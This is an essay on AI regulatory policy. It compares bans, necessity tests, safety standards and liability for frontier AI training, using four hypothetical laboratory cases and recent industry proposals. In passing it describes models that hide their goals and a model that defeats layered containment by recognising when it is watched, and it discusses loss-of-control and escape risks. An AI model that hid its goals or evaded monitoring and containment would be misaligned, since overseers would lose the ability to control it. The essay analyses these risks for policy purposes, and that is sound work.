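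Most authorisations would end without anyone committing a crime. After 12 months, the laboratory in the invented case would have a working model, and hospitals might depend on it to find new flaws. The officials could authorise its use for another year without allowing more training, have it locked away, or order its deletion. They should choose a default when they first grant the authorisation, because once the model works, the laboratory and the hospitals will press them to let the authorisation continue. Locking the model away is probably the best default, since officials can still delete it later.

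Deletion is also the hardest of these orders to verify. An inspector can watch staff erase every known copy of the model but cannot prove that no other copy exists. The best available evidence would be a record of every copy made since training began, kept by someone outside the laboratory. Even if every copy were deleted, the staff would know how they had built the model and could probably rebuild it faster and more cheaply.

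## Is a necessity test better than a ban or a safety standard?

Even perfect enforcement will not help if officials authorise the wrong programmes. A legislature that distrusts necessity tests could ban dangerous development outright, permit any programme that meets a safety standard, or let laboratories start without permission and make them pay for any harm they cause.

### Four hard cases

Suppose four laboratories come to the same regulator. In each case, the risk is the chance of a disaster such as a serious loss of control.

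1. A research institute wants to train a model that can hide its goals, so that it can test ways of detecting such models. Smaller models hide their goals too badly to be a useful test. Experts put the risk anywhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000.
2. A company has finished training a model and wants to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers would remove its safeguards and train it further on biology, as a thief might, on computers with no outside connection. The risk is 1 in 50,000.
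3. The laboratory in the hospital case wants to train its flaw-finding model, and officials have accepted the target of 90% coverage in 12 months. The risk is 1 in 1,000.
4. A company wants to train its largest general-purpose model yet. It plans to sell the model to all kinds of businesses and says that the model will speed up the discovery of medicines. The risk is 1 in 20,000.

We assume the ban covers all four programmes. Under the safety standard, the regulator permits a programme only if the whole range of estimates is below 1 in 10,000.

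| Programme | Flat prohibition | Necessity test | Safety standard | Necessity and safety together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Refused | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Weapons test | Refused | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Hospital software | Refused | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Medical promise | Refused | Refused | Permitted | Refused |

The necessity test produces the oddest results. Officials would permit the hospital programme but refuse the medical one, even though the medical one is 20 times less likely to end in disaster. Their reason would be that narrower models, trained only on proteins and chemical compounds, might find the same medicines at less risk. A patient waiting for a treatment could reasonably object to that decision.

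The company might still pass the necessity test if it named a disease and showed that narrower models had failed, but a general promise would not be enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, gives treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. These are good reasons to want progress in general, but they do not show that anyone needs a particular training run.

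The weapons test meets the necessity requirement only if officials accept the aim of learning what the model can do. If the aim is to protect the public from this model, the company could delete it instead. The company would reply that it wants to sell the model, and officials would then have to decide whether that is a permitted aim. The weapons test is easier to justify if someone may already have stolen a copy, because the government would need to know how dangerous that copy is.

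### The case for a flat prohibition

The fullest case for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The hospital laboratory's chips would reach the upper limit within three days.

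Officials who grant licences must be able to tell safe programmes from dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to give advanced AI human values. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against far less likely accidents in the nuclear industry. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but think superintelligence is an exception.

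A mistake could also be permanent. If a regulator wrongly approves 1 in 50 of the applications it ought to refuse, and receives 30 such applications over several years, the chance that it approves at least one is about 45%. With most hazards, officials could learn from the mistake and tighten the rule. If the approved programme produced a system that nobody could shut down, they might not get the chance. A ban removes the danger of officials approving such a programme, although a company could still break the ban in secret.

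Claims of need are also hard to disprove. A laboratory that explains why five safer methods would fail will look convincing, even if it leaves out a sixth that would work. The law can put the burden of proof on the laboratory, but officials still have to think of the sixth method. Under a ban, a prosecutor only has to prove that the laboratory did the work.

Supporters of a ban also warn that exceptions grow, but the record is mixed. Exemptions for methyl bromide shrank to nothing under annual review, while quarantine treatment, which the Montreal Protocol exempted from the test, still used thousands of tonnes a year. American presidents have repeatedly used the emergency exception for arms sales, and nobody outside the executive has to check their claims that an emergency exists. Unreviewed exceptions seem to be the main problem, so this argument supports strict review almost as well as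 it supports a ban.

### A ban that could end

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

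These conditions apply to superintelligence as a whole, so a company could not get an exemption by showing that its own project was unusually useful or careful. They also leave out necessity, so if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, nobody would have to show that it was needed.

The Statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists. This matters because many leading experts work for companies that want to build these systems, while a few determined critics could prevent complete agreement indefinitely. A legislature could ask a scientific academy to assess the evidence and then vote on whether to lift the ban. The vote would measure public support better than an opinion poll. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement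 and 5% support for the status quo, but the results of campaigners' polls can depend heavily on the wording.

OpenAI proposed similar conditions in September 2026 for AI that improves itself without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that developers should not pursue such AI until they can do so safely, and that the decision should depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". But OpenAI asked for international standards, while the Statement's signatories want a prohibition first.

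### Objections to a ban

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. The text accompanying the Statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A model that could shut down every power grid but was poor at law and music might meet that description but not the Statement's. A ban based on the Statement's description might not cover any of the four hard cases.

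A limit on computing power is clearer, but proposals disagree about where to set it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, while the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Under that bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval would stop officials from loosening the rule on their own, but it could also leave an outdated limit in place while developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

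Licensing proposals also have trouble defining which models they cover. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulation. But a poor definition does more harm under a ban. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has to abandon the work, whereas under a necessity test or a safety standard the developer can at least apply for permission.

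The loss of safety research is a more serious objection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed but employees discovered while using a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and then restored limited access. It could not have learned all of this from a weaker model.

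Other research can use less dangerous models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Officials applying a necessity test could require the research institute to start with smaller models in the same way before accepting that it needs a larger one. Under a flat ban, the institute could not train the larger model even if it had learned everything it could from the smaller ones.

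A ban might also push development abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want a global agreement, with inspectors monitoring any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 would have cost about $500,000 in 2025), though they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for one. A company could also move abroad to escape a strict necessity test or safety standard, so the risk of relocation is a weak reason to prefer either of them to a ban.

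### The case for a safety standard

Some AI developers have supported safety standards for years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that would inspect the most capable systems and test whether they met safety standards. Less capable models would not have needed a licence. That year, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing the release of advanced models and possibly their development.

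*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a more detailed plan, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. Before training, a developer would need an authorisation that described the model, set a timetable, estimated how its abilities would grow and verified its security. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it.

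The plan cites American commercial aviation's impressive safety record, with only two deaths from 2010 to the plan's publication in 2024. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators found that FAA staff had not fully understood a new piece of flight-control software. AI regulators would have to assess unfamiliar software in every application.

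Many safety standards require the developer to present a safety case. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to release. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

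On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI gains complex new abilities that make its safety harder to demonstrate than that of planes or nuclear plants.

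OpenAI's internal procedure is fairly demanding. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

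The reviewers in OpenAI's plan work for the company that wants to train the model. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines also don't cover internal use or public release. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, though he is unsure whether it would be enough. A government regulator could use the same written dissent and veto but give them to people outside the company.

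Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes a law closer to a safety standard. It would let the government block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

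One clear advantage of a safety standard over a necessity test is that officials would consider only the risk, so the hospital laboratory would gain nothing by asking for 81% coverage instead of 80%. Officials would not have to choose a target, search for alternatives or decide which medicines society needs.

### When nobody can show that a programme is safe

OpenAI's experience also shows how hard it can be to apply a safety standard. Its tests had missed the failures it described in July, so a safety case based on those tests would have been wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. It therefore relies heavily on isolated test environments, but it learned from the attack on Hugging Face not to depend on those alone.

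The company responds by using several layers of protection. Suppose there are three layers and each fails 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about 1 time in 8,000. But a model that is good at breaking into computers and recognising when people are watching might defeat all three for the same reason. At worst, they would then fail together 1 time in 20. A developer can test each layer and still have little idea which figure is closer to the truth.

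A regulator that enforced its ceiling would have to refuse these programmes, so the safety standard would become a ban in practice. The regulator would then face pressure to accept weaker evidence so that some laboratories could pass. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks the company has relied too much on fixing problems as they appear. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

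*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as requiring AI to be safe and secure, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. It argues that many safety practices are new and that developers are better placed than regulators to improve them. This approach is sensible for ordinary AI products, but for a programme that might cause a catastrophe, it gives a great deal of discretion to the company that wants to go ahead. The paper partly addresses this by calling for close outside supervision.

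Officials would also need to know when a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them with its own internal code.

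### Dangerous work that nobody needs

A safety standard can also permit too much. The commercial run in the fourth case, with a risk of 1 in 20,000, would pass even if the company dropped its medical promise and planned instead to make slightly better advertisements. If 20 companies ran similar programmes, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000, as high as the hospital programme's. The public would bear this risk even if one model could have done the work of all 20.

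Supporters of a safety standard would say that officials are bad at predicting which inventions people will need. That is a strong objection to a necessity test for most products, because buyers can decide for themselves and bear much of the risk. It is weaker when an accident could kill people who never use the product.

American drug law offers a middle course between a safety standard and a necessity test. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Amendments in 1962 also required trials showing that the drug worked, so safety alone was no longer enough. A company does not generally have to show that no safer drug exists.

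An AI regulator could similarly require evidence that a model would achieve something useful, without making the company rule out every alternative. This would stop the training run for better advertisements if the law did not recognise advertising as a useful aim, but not the medical run, since a large model probably would help to find medicines.

### Requiring both

A combined rule would permit only programmes that were necessary and below the risk ceiling. Critics could object that no programme would meet both conditions. If no weaker model will do the job, the model needed is probably very capable, and very capable models are the hardest to show to be safe. In the table, the safety research and the hospital programme both fail for this reason.

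But the weapons test passes because it is short, uses an existing model and needs no outside connection, so the company can keep the risk low without defeating the test's purpose. Other narrow jobs, such as checking whether a repaired safeguard works, might pass for similar reasons. The combined rule would therefore probably favour small, contained tests over large training runs, which many people who worry about catastrophe would welcome.

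The research institute could also try again. It might split its programme into stages, start with a smaller model in a sealed building, and use the results to narrow the range of its risk estimate. If the top of that range fell below 1 in 10,000, officials could authorise the next stage under the existing law. Under a flat prohibition, the institute would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

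Some applicants would still spend years preparing cases that could never succeed. If officials expect to refuse every large programme for the foreseeable future, a ban would be simpler and more honest. A necessity test would also be more likely to be weakened over time, because a regulator that refuses every application will face complaints that the test is impossible to pass.

### Doing without permission

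President Trump rejects calls for AI regulation and has called them a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Others want rules but wouldn't require developers to get permission first. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The rules would probably cover only the largest companies, because the framework behind the bill covers developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

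Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent, foreseeable threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order, and a federal judge would decide whether to grant it.

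All four laboratories could start work under this bill, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control some months later would hardly count as imminent, and the power to block covers only release and use. The bill would still give the public more information than it gets now, and officials would not have to judge technical forecasts they may not understand. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival bill in the House. Amodei's proposals the following month went further, since they would let the government block training.

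Liability gives a company a reason to take precautions, because it has to pay for the harm it causes, and no official has to approve its plans. This suits accidents that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it expects the run to earn $5 billion, it will go ahead. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and few insurers could cover a $10 trillion loss.

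A legislature can combine liability with any of the other rules. InfoCom reports that Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they had met every safety requirement. An authorised laboratory would then still have a reason to fix a danger that officials had missed.
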